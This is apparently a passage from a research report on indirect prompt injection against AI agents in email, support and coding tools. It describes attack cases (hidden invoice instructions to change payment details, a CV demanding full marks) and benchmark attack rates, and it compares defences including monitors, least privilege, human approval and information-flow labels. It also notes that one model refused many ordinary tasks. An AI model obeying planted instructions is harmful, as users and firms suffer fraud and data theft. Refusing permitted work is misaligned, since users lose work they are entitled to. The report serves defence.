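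This attack needs much less from the AI than EchoLeak did. The employee takes the harmful action after reading a misleading summary, so the assistant doesn't have to search for secrets or contact an outside server. Blocking the assistant's outgoing web requests would therefore not stop the attack. The email also looked like ordinary internal correspondence, so an assistant that trusted messages from colleagues might have trusted this one.

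Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims. Barracuda's other real-world examples included an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who carried out the task would have sent money to the attacker. Another was a CV containing instructions for a screening program to give the applicant full marks. Mascellino does not say whether either attack worked.

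*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for this purpose. Such tools would make attacks easier to repeat, but their development is evidence of interest, not of successful theft.

The largest public count of planted instructions comes from the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, then removed tutorials and articles that merely discussed such attacks. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Further cases from two search engines for internet-connected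 machines brought the total to 15,387.

The true number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses instructions with unfamiliar wording. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the instances found.

Much of this text has little to do with theft. Roughly 4,000 of the instructions are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to detect AI bots, and about 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. Others are meant to disrupt any program that reads the page. Website operators wrote 81% of the instances in the Common Crawl sample themselves. Only 220 instances, or 1.8%, were text that visitors left on someone else's site, such as forum comments, which are the closest parallel to a stranger's message in a business tool. The sample contains only public pages, so it cannot show how often outsiders plant instructions in company mailboxes, support desks or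 wikis.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the instructions the team had found. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarise pages supplied in four formats. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. These low rates apply to a summarising task and to mostly crude, recycled instructions. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, the researchers wrote their emails for one particular assistant and could revise them until they worked.

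## The case for making the model resist injected instructions

Almost every attack described so far worked because a model obeyed text from someone who had no right to give it instructions. Supporters of model-level defences argue that this fault should be corrected in the model. If the model followed instructions only from people entitled to give them, a company could keep its mailbox, support desk and code connected to an agent without redesigning the tools or removing permissions, and the agent could still do every task it does now.

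Another reason to leave the decision to a model instead of a fixed rule is that the right action can depend on what the user meant. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user wanted a summary, that sentence is just text to summarise. If the user asked the agent to do whatever the document says, the agent should send the report. The record of who wrote the document would be identical in both cases, so it can't determine which action is right.

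### Training, marking, filtering and monitoring

The most direct method is to train the model to rank messages by authority. The developer's standing instructions usually rank highest, then the user's requests, then anything a tool returns. Developers train the model on conversations in which these messages conflict, so that it learns to prefer the answer that follows the higher-ranking one.

Other methods change what the model reads instead of changing the model. Spotlighting, which Microsoft used in Azure DevOps, puts markers around outside text. A program can also repeat the user's request after the outside text, or have a second model rewrite that text in neutral language before the main model reads it. Filters block a suspicious message or remove the suspected instructions from it.

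Monitors check what the agent does. One called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the same call appears in both, the outside text probably prompted it.

A company can add most of these defences to an agent it already has. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they generally rely on behaviour a model has learned, so they offer no hard guarantee.

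The benefit also varies from model to model. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested three small or older models on invented financial, legal and general documents, with attacks written to read like the rest of the document. Markers cut the attack success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 14.4% to 6.7%, but made no real difference on Llama 3.1 8B (22.2% without them, 23.3% with them) or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rewriting the text lowered the rate on all three, to between 3.3% and 10.0%. Each figure comes from 90 trials, and another model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

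Pai's results also show that testing only crude attacks can underestimate a model's vulnerability. Without any added defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every crude attack that openly told it to ignore its instructions, but less obvious attacks succeeded about one time in seven.

### Attack rates on 2026 models

The best evidence for this view is how much the newest models have improved without any added defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of the AgentDojo test suite in which several agents share each task. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and chat work, with injections planted in the data the agent reads. Across 949 attacked tasks per model, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and 0% on GPT-5.5.

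A low rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. That may explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed barely a quarter of the ordinary tasks, had a rate of only 2.1%, while the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro had 24.6%. Weakness cannot explain the result for GPT-5.5, which completed most of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5 is harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks and became cautious. If so, Fable 5's rate of 1.5% may not carry over to a real office.

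The developers' own tests also suggest that models are getting better at resisting injected instructions. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the safety report published with the model. Adaptive attackers with 200 attempts at each scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that the closely related Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

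Attacks through outside data (indirect injection) remain much harder to resist than attacks typed into the chat (direct injection). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection in October 2026. If the scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded, hundreds of times the direct rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same kind of gap for the previous generation.

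The rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. The 2.09% for Opus 4.8 was for coding. When the same model controlled a web browser with extended reasoning switched on, single attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time, as the technology site VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's additional safeguards brought that down to 0.5%, with most of the improvement coming from protections around the model rather than the model's resistance. Because rates can differ this much between tasks, a company should be wary of applying a coding score to an agent that answers support tickets.

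### Attackers who can try again

A benchmark usually presents a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can see which attacks fail and write different ones, as the researchers who attacked Cursor and Copilot did. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn against treating the zero for GPT-5.5 as evidence of general robustness, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed.

Public competitions come closer to this situation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran one at Gray Swan AI, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. Contestants had to hijack an agent and keep the user from noticing. According to Dziemian's post on the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.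 Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes tests of 50 agents on the same company's platform, in which contestants got every agent to break its rules, at a rate of one violation in every 25 chats.

These contests show that skilled people can get past every model they were given, but not that doing so is easy. A model counts as beaten even if only one of thousands of attempts succeeded, and when one chat in 25 produced a violation, the other 24 produced none.

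PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* extends the finding to newer models. The company, which sells protection against these attacks, built a benchmark from longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also says that no other known benchmark has recorded a success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which implies that the model had resisted those other tests.

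Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, again reported by VentureBeat, give an idea of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The attackers needed up to 200, so they must have succeeded quickly in some situations and failed repeatedly in others. Persistence still more than quadrupled the success rate, so the single-attempt figure alone badly understates the danger.

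### Familiar tests and new ones

A model can also look safer than it is when its testers keep using similar attacks. Chang and colleagues classified injections by nine properties, including whether the attack is on the same subject as the user's request and whether it adds an action or only changes the content of an expected one. Of the 144 possible pairings of two properties, 19 appeared in none of the nine benchmarks they checked. One collection holds 208,095 attacks, but they all belong to four scenarios.

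To see whether the gaps matter, the team took 40 attacked office tasks from AgentDojo and had a language model write a new version of each. The new attacks stay close to the subject of the user's request and change the content of an expected action, for example by making the agent report a lower total than the invoice shows.

The team ran both sets on GPT-5.6-Luna, alone and with four added defences, and on a model that Meta had trained to resist injection. None of the original attacks succeeded against any of these arrangements. The new ones gave different results:

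| Arrangement | Successes on the 40 new cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defence | 7 (17.5%) |
| Meta SecAlign-70B, trained to resist injection | 7 (17.5%) |
| MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 8 (20%) |
| DeBERTa, a small model that detects injections | 3 (7.5%) |
| A language model that removes suspected instructions | 3 (7.5%) |
| CaMeL, which plans before reading outside data | 1 (2.5%) |

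With only 40 cases, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 32%. The difference between seven and three could easily be chance, so the table isn't enough to rank the defences with any confidence. The difference between none and seven is less likely to be chance, although Chang and colleagues had chosen Luna partly because it did so well on the original cases.

The result is uncomfortable because so little effort went into the new attacks. The team kept a new case if it had the requested properties, whether or not it fooled the model, whereas a real attacker would keep the ones that worked.

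These properties are also not unusual. Chang and colleagues classify the GitHub attack that exposed an owner's salary as relevant to the user's request, because the planted issue looked like ordinary work on the repository. Attackers who write to a support desk or an issue tracker have good reason to make their text look like ordinary work too.

### Where the injection appears in the task

A benchmark can also understate the danger if the agent never reaches the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) varied which tool result contained the injection, from the first to the fifth, over 20 scenarios run on GPT-4o-mini. "Depth" here counts tool calls within a single task, not the business programs the text has passed through.

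The success rate fell from 60% at the first result to 20% at the second, 10% at the third and zero at the fourth and fifth. This was mostly because the agent had finished before it reached the injected text, not because models grow more resistant as a task goes on. When the text was in the second or third result, the agent stopped too early in 13 of 20 trials. All the scenarios needed only three tool calls, so the agent would normally have finished before a fourth or fifth result.

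In trials where the agent reached the injection, it followed the instruction in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. There were too few trials to show whether the agent is less likely to follow an instruction that appears later. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injected instructions at any position, partly because it resisted them and partly because it called fewer tools.

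Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 12 of the 18 successful attacks. That figure is a poor guide for business tools. An agent that sorts the day's tickets has to read all of them, and any of them may contain a stranger's text. When a developer asks about a particular ticket, as in the Cursor demonstration, the agent reads the attacker's text almost immediately.

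### What a 1% failure rate means

Suppose that an agent follows 1% of the injected instructions it reads, a rate within the range of the developers' recent figures, and that it reads 10,000 messages from outsiders, almost all of them harmless. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the agent reads ten attacks, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a determined attacker sends 300 of the messages, the chance rises to about 95%.

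This arithmetic assumes that the 1% holds for real attacks as well as test attacks, that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, and that the agent has a tool through which it can do harm. It also assumes that nobody notices the failures and steps in. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that attempts are not independent, and that repeated attempts on one agent raise the chance of success by less than the formula predicts. But if successes cluster, a message that works once is likely to work again, including at other companies that use the same model. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks on one model also worked on others.

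Defenders of model training can fairly reply that nobody should expect one protection to do everything. At GPT-4.1's rate of 36%, an attacker would need about three attempts on average, and at 1% about 100. Sending 100 emails is easy if the company's agent quietly ignores them, but it becomes hard if the agent reports each suspected injection and somebody blocks the sender.

Other protections can also reduce a low attack success rate further. If 1% of attacks got past the model and a separate control stopped nine in ten of those, 0.1% would succeed. A second learned defence may stop fewer, because an instruction that looks like normal work can get past a filter for the same reason that it gets past the model. A rule in ordinary program code that blocks the agent from sending data outside the company would hold however persuasive the message was.

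Such a rule would not prevent the altered invoice total, however. In that attack, the agent reads the document it was supposed to read and gives the user the summary they asked for, without calling a forbidden tool or sending data anywhere. The wrong number may go unnoticed unless the model detects it or the user checks the invoice.

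## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

A company can also assume that an injected instruction will sooner or later get past the model, and limit the agent's permissions so that it does little harm. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The limits stay the same whatever the agent reads, so nobody has to judge whether a piece of text is an attack.

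OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before another independent decision is needed. In the guide's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. Its permission to pay invoices should therefore be narrower than its access to the payment system.

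Governments have taken up the same principle. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few of the agents in the published attack chains would have met that standard, since most could read private code, customer records or an employee's mailbox.

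### Removing one part of the lethal trifecta

Willison, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, writes that he knows only one way to prevent attacks that exploit the lethal trifecta, which is to remove one of its three parts. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
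- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter records, files or settings) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer can let it read messages only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no private data. Alternatively, the assistant can read everything but send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each option removes something people want from an email assistant.

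Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only sending data out. But Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent can do harm if it reads untrusted text and can change things, even without access to private data. The Cline compromise supports this objection, since the triage agent held no publishing credentials. However, a careful designer might have counted the cache the agent shared with the nightly job as a sensitive system.

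Supabase's September 2025 advice starts with limiting the agent's access to private data. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and had experimented with classifiers, but found that these reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now recommends never connecting an agent to a production database, which holds customers' live records, and using a development copy or anonymised data instead. It also offers a read-only mode and settings that restrict the agent to a single project or to chosen groups of tools.

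Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even when the agent is in read-only mode. The agent can still read whatever its database role can read, and if it has another tool that makes web requests, it can use that tool to send the data out. In General Analysis's demonstration, the attacker could not have stolen the access tokens if the agent's role had been able to read the support tickets but not the table of tokens.

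Untrusted content is harder to remove. Cursor's advice to connect only servers with trusted content would remove it, but Willison points out that attackers have many ways to get text in front of a model. Meta suggests filtering an internal coding agent's data by author before the agent reads it. That requires a reliable record of who wrote the text, and copying a customer's email from Zendesk into Jira can lose that record.

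A company can restrict outgoing data by limiting the web addresses an agent may open. Meta's example is a travel assistant that opens only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself. This would block a common method in the published chains, in which the agent adds stolen data to a web address. However, data can still leave through a permitted service if that service can be misused. EchoLeak sent its data out through a Microsoft service that the browser rule allowed.

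### Separate agents and supervised tools

A company can also divide the three properties between agents. The six agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, with defined roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" and strict controls on what one agent hands to another. At a support desk, one agent could read tickets and another could query the customer database, with neither able to do both.

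This works only if the handover is narrow. A free-text summary from the first agent may carry an attacker's instructions, whereas an order number or a choice from a fixed list leaves much less room for them. ServiceNow had let a summarising agent bring in a more powerful one, and AppOmni recommends a similar separation there, with each team limited to the agents needed for one task. An attack could still succeed, but it could use only that team's powers.

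AppOmni also recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, so that a person reviews each action first. One ServiceNow setting, off by default, can cancel this protection. If an administrator turns it on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool also runs its supervised tools autonomously.

### Useful agents often need all three

Companies often buy agents because they combine these powers. To answer a question about a late order, a support agent has to read the customer's message, look up the order and reply. Meta acknowledges that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background processes where stopping for a person's approval is disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards tools with less oversight.

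For narrow tasks, much of this conflict disappears if the company limits each power instead of removing it. A support agent that can look up only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and reply only to that customer, still has access to private data and a way to send it out. But an attacker who hijacked it would mostly get their own data back, provided that ordinary code had confirmed their identity and chosen the records. The approach works less well for an assistant that helps a developer with any task, because nobody can predict which files and tools the next request will need.

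### Controls that miss a route

An agent's permissions can also allow more than they appear to. Turning off web search for Atlassian's Rovo did not stop the agent from opening web addresses, and Cursor's protection for external files did not stop its agent from reading them. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them, because an update may let a read-only connector write data.

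Users grant agents some of their widest permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing the agent to start an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because an interpreter can run nearly anything.

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. If the database itself blocks access to a table, the block applies to every tool the agent has, including any the administrator has forgotten. A switch in the agent's settings, by contrast, may cover only the tool its designers had in mind.

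### How carefully people review requests

Human approval is the most flexible of these limits, since a person can allow any action that turns out to be legitimate. It also depends on that person paying attention, and several studies from 2026 measured how well people do.

The largest study comes from Anthropic. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people supervising agents, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have differed from the others.

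The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to replace most approval requests in Claude Code with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier is a learned defence that also fails sometimes, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

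In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate is only weak evidence that people don't check what the agent does. The fact that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off is stronger evidence.

Developers describe the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

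*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to damage. In 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's permission request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

Even an attentive person may not have the information needed to refuse an agent's request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted. The only sign of trouble is in an earlier step, which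 an ordinary approval request does not show.

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on such requests, half of them unsafe. The volunteers used one of four approval screens, including these three:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
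| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the ordinary screen. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and people don't expect them.

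People outside the software industry also let through many actions that an agent was not assigned. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. The test had no attacker, and some of the extra actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, looked helpful.

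Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of them. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mostly because they approved the others when asked. Yan assigned some of the group's members outside the original random draw, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, people who could have set firm limits mostly chose to decide later, which is a reason for a company to set the important limits itself. The six agencies likewise want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval.

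A compromised agent can also deceive its reviewers. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found widespread susceptibility to this kind of deception. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user's work, along with checks that take little effort.

### Fixed limits and limits that depend on the data

These findings weaken the case for approval much more than for the other limits. A database role or a blocked address works the same way however many requests the agent makes. With those limits in place, a company can reserve approval for a few consequential actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people review larger, less frequent requests more carefully, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

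Supporters can also point out that most of these limits need no new research. A developer can switch a database connection to read-only or separate two ServiceNow agents today. Meta offers its rule as a supplement to least privilege, for use until research allows models to detect and refuse injected instructions reliably. Users may also readily accept some of the restrictions. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

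The main drawback of a fixed limit is that it applies to every run, including the harmless ones. If an agent is barred from emailing people outside the company, the ban holds even when everything it has read came from colleagues. A rule based on data labels would allow the email until the agent had read something a stranger could have written, then block it or ask a person. The fixed limit is cruder, but it works without any record of where the data came from.

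As a compromise, Meta allows an agent to change its permissions once during a session. The agent can start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The switch depends on the stage of the task, not on what the agent has read, so the agent loses that ability even if every web page was harmless.

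## The case for labelling data and checking labels before each action

Information-flow control (IFC) is the general term for defences that label data and check the labels before each tool call. Unlike a fixed limit, IFC is meant to block only risky runs.

The check uses labels based on where data came from, so it does not need to recognise an attack. A genuine bug report and a malicious one come from the same kind of source and get the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the text until it gets past the model.

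Labels can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests 19 models in business systems such as Slack, Jira and Zendesk. Every model followed at least one piece of planted text. All but one disclosed sensitive information to people who should not have received it, and twelve told a customer a confidential score. One of the benchmark's lessons for companies is to enforce data rules outside the model.

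### Denning's lattice

The theory dates from 1976, when Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* addressed a gap in the access controls of the time. Those controls determined whether a program could open a file, but mostly did not track where the contents went afterwards. A program that could read a secret file and write to a public one could copy the first into the second. Many of the published attack chains exploit the same gap, because each system checked the account's permissions but none tracked where the text went.

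Denning assigned every file, variable and user to a security class and specified which classes information could flow between. In a military system, the classes might be unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, and information could move up the scale but never down. Another example used medical, financial and criminal records. Anything derived from both medical and financial records could go only to places cleared for both.

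Denning then worked out the properties that any consistent set of such rules must have. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, it must also be allowed to copy *a* directly to *c*. Otherwise, it could use two permitted steps to make a forbidden copy. When a program combines two values, the result should get the lowest class that both values may flow into, which is called the join of their classes. An ordered set of classes is a lattice if any two classes have a join and also a highest class that may flow into both.

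This structure makes enforcement practical because a sequence of steps respects the order if each step does. A program can therefore check each action as it comes up, without predicting the rest of the task.

Denning's paper was mainly about confidentiality. *SPA* (2026), which applies IFC to agents that keep information between requests, traces the confidentiality rule to the Bell–LaPadula model and the integrity rule to Biba. Under Biba's rule, data from an unreliable source must not influence an action that requires reliable data. Prompt injection breaks this rule, and the data theft that often follows breaks the confidentiality rule.

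### How labels combine

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft adapted this theory to AI agents in 2025 and built a system called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). In its simplest form, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and either public (L, for low confidentiality) or secret (H, for high). The order is:

T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

The symbol ⊑ means that data with the label on the left may flow to a place meant for data with the label on the right. Trusted data is at the bottom because the higher label in both orders brings more restrictions. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the more restrictive one, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. For example, if an agent summarises a trusted document and an untrusted one together, the summary is untrusted.

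Each piece of data has both kinds of label. An untrusted public web page is (U, L) and a trusted secret report is (T, H). Once an agent has read both, the join of their labels is (U, H), which neither source had alone. This combination is the most dangerous because a stranger may be steering an agent that holds secrets.

Two levels of secrecy are too crude for most offices, where a document may be open to one team and closed to the next. A confidentiality label can instead list the people who may read the data. Suppose that A, B and C may read document *x*, while B, C and D may read document *y*. Only people who may read both documents may read a text that draws on both, so the join is the intersection of the two sets:

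{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An integrity label can likewise list everyone who could have written the data. If A, B and C can write to *x*, and B, C and D can write to *y*, any of the four could have influenced the combined text. The join is now the union:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

As an agent reads more, the set of permitted readers can only shrink and the set of possible writers can only grow.

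Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June 2026, applies the reader sets to an email inbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. After reading both, the agent can write only for readers in {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}, which contains only Alex, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could send the reply without asking.

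### The agent loop with labels

IFC adds some bookkeeping to the ordinary agent loop. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. From then on, the program around the model repeats four steps:

1. When a tool returns a result, the program labels it. The label can cover the whole result or a single field, so an email's automatic timestamp may be trusted while its body is not.
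2. The program adds the result to the conversation and raises the conversation's label to the join of its old label and the new one.
3. The program sends the conversation to the model. Anything the model produces, including a request for another tool call, gets the label of everything the model was given.
4. Before making a requested call, the program compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. It then either makes the call or refuses it. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, it also told the model about a refusal, so that the model could try another way.

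The third step is deliberately cautious. An untrusted email may not affect the model's next request, but the program cannot reliably detect whether it did. FIDES therefore treats everything in the conversation as a possible influence on the model, so one customer's ticket makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. According to *Kairos* (2026), which describes another enforcement system for agents, tracking individual values through a language model's inference remains an open problem. Some researchers are trying to narrow the labels.

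### Two policies and what each misses

Labels protect nothing until a policy attaches consequences to them. Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies.

Under the integrity policy, an agent may take a consequential action only if the request and its arguments are trusted. Which actions count as consequential depends on the tool, but sending money, deleting a file and changing a password are clear cases. Under the confidentiality policy, a tool may send data only if everyone who can read the destination is a permitted reader of the data. For an email, every recipient must be a permitted reader.

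The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. A malicious ticket could still lead an agent to delete records, or to send a false notice to colleagues who are allowed to read everything in it. The policy limits the damage by keeping secrets from the attacker.

The integrity policy has the opposite weakness, because it lets an agent that has read only trusted text send a secret to anyone. Costa and colleagues treat such a release as intentional because no outsider could have prompted it, an arrangement called robust declassification. But a model can also release data by mistake. If Alex's company treats emails from colleagues as trusted, the integrity policy alone would let the agent send Marco the sales figures.

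A developer can require a tool call to satisfy both policies or only one of them. Costa and colleagues used different rules for different tools in their tests. An email had to satisfy only one policy, so the program refused to send it only if a stranger might be steering the agent and the email would also show data to an unauthorised reader. A user could therefore deliberately share a confidential file with someone new, and an agent that had read a stranger's message could still write to people who were allowed to see the contents. Adding people to a calendar event required both policies. Payments and password changes required a trusted context.

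### What FIDES adds

If an agent relies on labels and policies alone, reading one email from outside makes its conversation untrusted, and it can no longer do much of what the user asked for. FIDES is designed to keep the conversation's label low by keeping restricted text out of it.

When a tool returns something that would raise the label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Fields that would not raise the label stay visible. The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call, and the program fills in the contents when it makes the call.

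Suppose a user asks an agent to send their three latest emails to a colleague in a Slack message. A basic agent reads the emails before it tries to send the message, so the conversation already contains text from strangers and an integrity policy would block the message. With FIDES, the model requests the emails, receives a variable name instead of their text, and then requests to send that variable to the colleague. No email could have influenced the decision to send or the choice of recipient, so the request is trusted even though the text it delivers is not.

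If the user wants a summary, a model has to read the emails. FIDES gives the variable holding them to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. Willison had proposed this division of work as the "Dual LLM pattern". An attacker's email can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but cannot determine who receives it.

For some tasks, the main model needs information from the untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. In such cases, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no, and pass only that answer to the main model.

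A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. It can be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction, a web address or an account number. FIDES records the type of answer as part of the label and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A developer can then write a policy that lets an agent create a calendar event after an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not after untrusted free text.

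This is a deliberate exception to the integrity policy, and it needs care because whoever wrote the email still decides whether the answer is yes. In the meeting example, the agent then asks the quarantined model for the date and participants, which come from the same email, so the attacker may choose those too. That may be tolerable for a meeting, but for a payment the developer would want the amount and account number to be trusted as well. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a policy that allows one such answer should also limit how many the agent can collect.

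### The issue-triage example

Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature in version 1.3.0 of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) shows how FIDES works with an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The agent can read issues, read and write files, and post public comments.

The developer labels all issue text untrusted, because anyone may have written it, and also labels it public if the repository is public. File contents are labelled trusted and private. The comment tool accepts only public data, and the file-writing tool cannot run once the agent has read anything untrusted.

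A stranger then opens an issue that looks like a bug report but also instructs the agent to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. Microsoft assumes that the model is fooled:

| Step | Label of the result | Label of the conversation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for triage | – | trusted, public | – |
| The agent reads the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
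| The agent reads the file of secrets | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allowed |
| The agent tries to post the secrets | – | untrusted, private | refused, because the comment tool accepts only public data |

If the issue had told the agent to change a file instead, the program would have refused that call because the conversation was untrusted.

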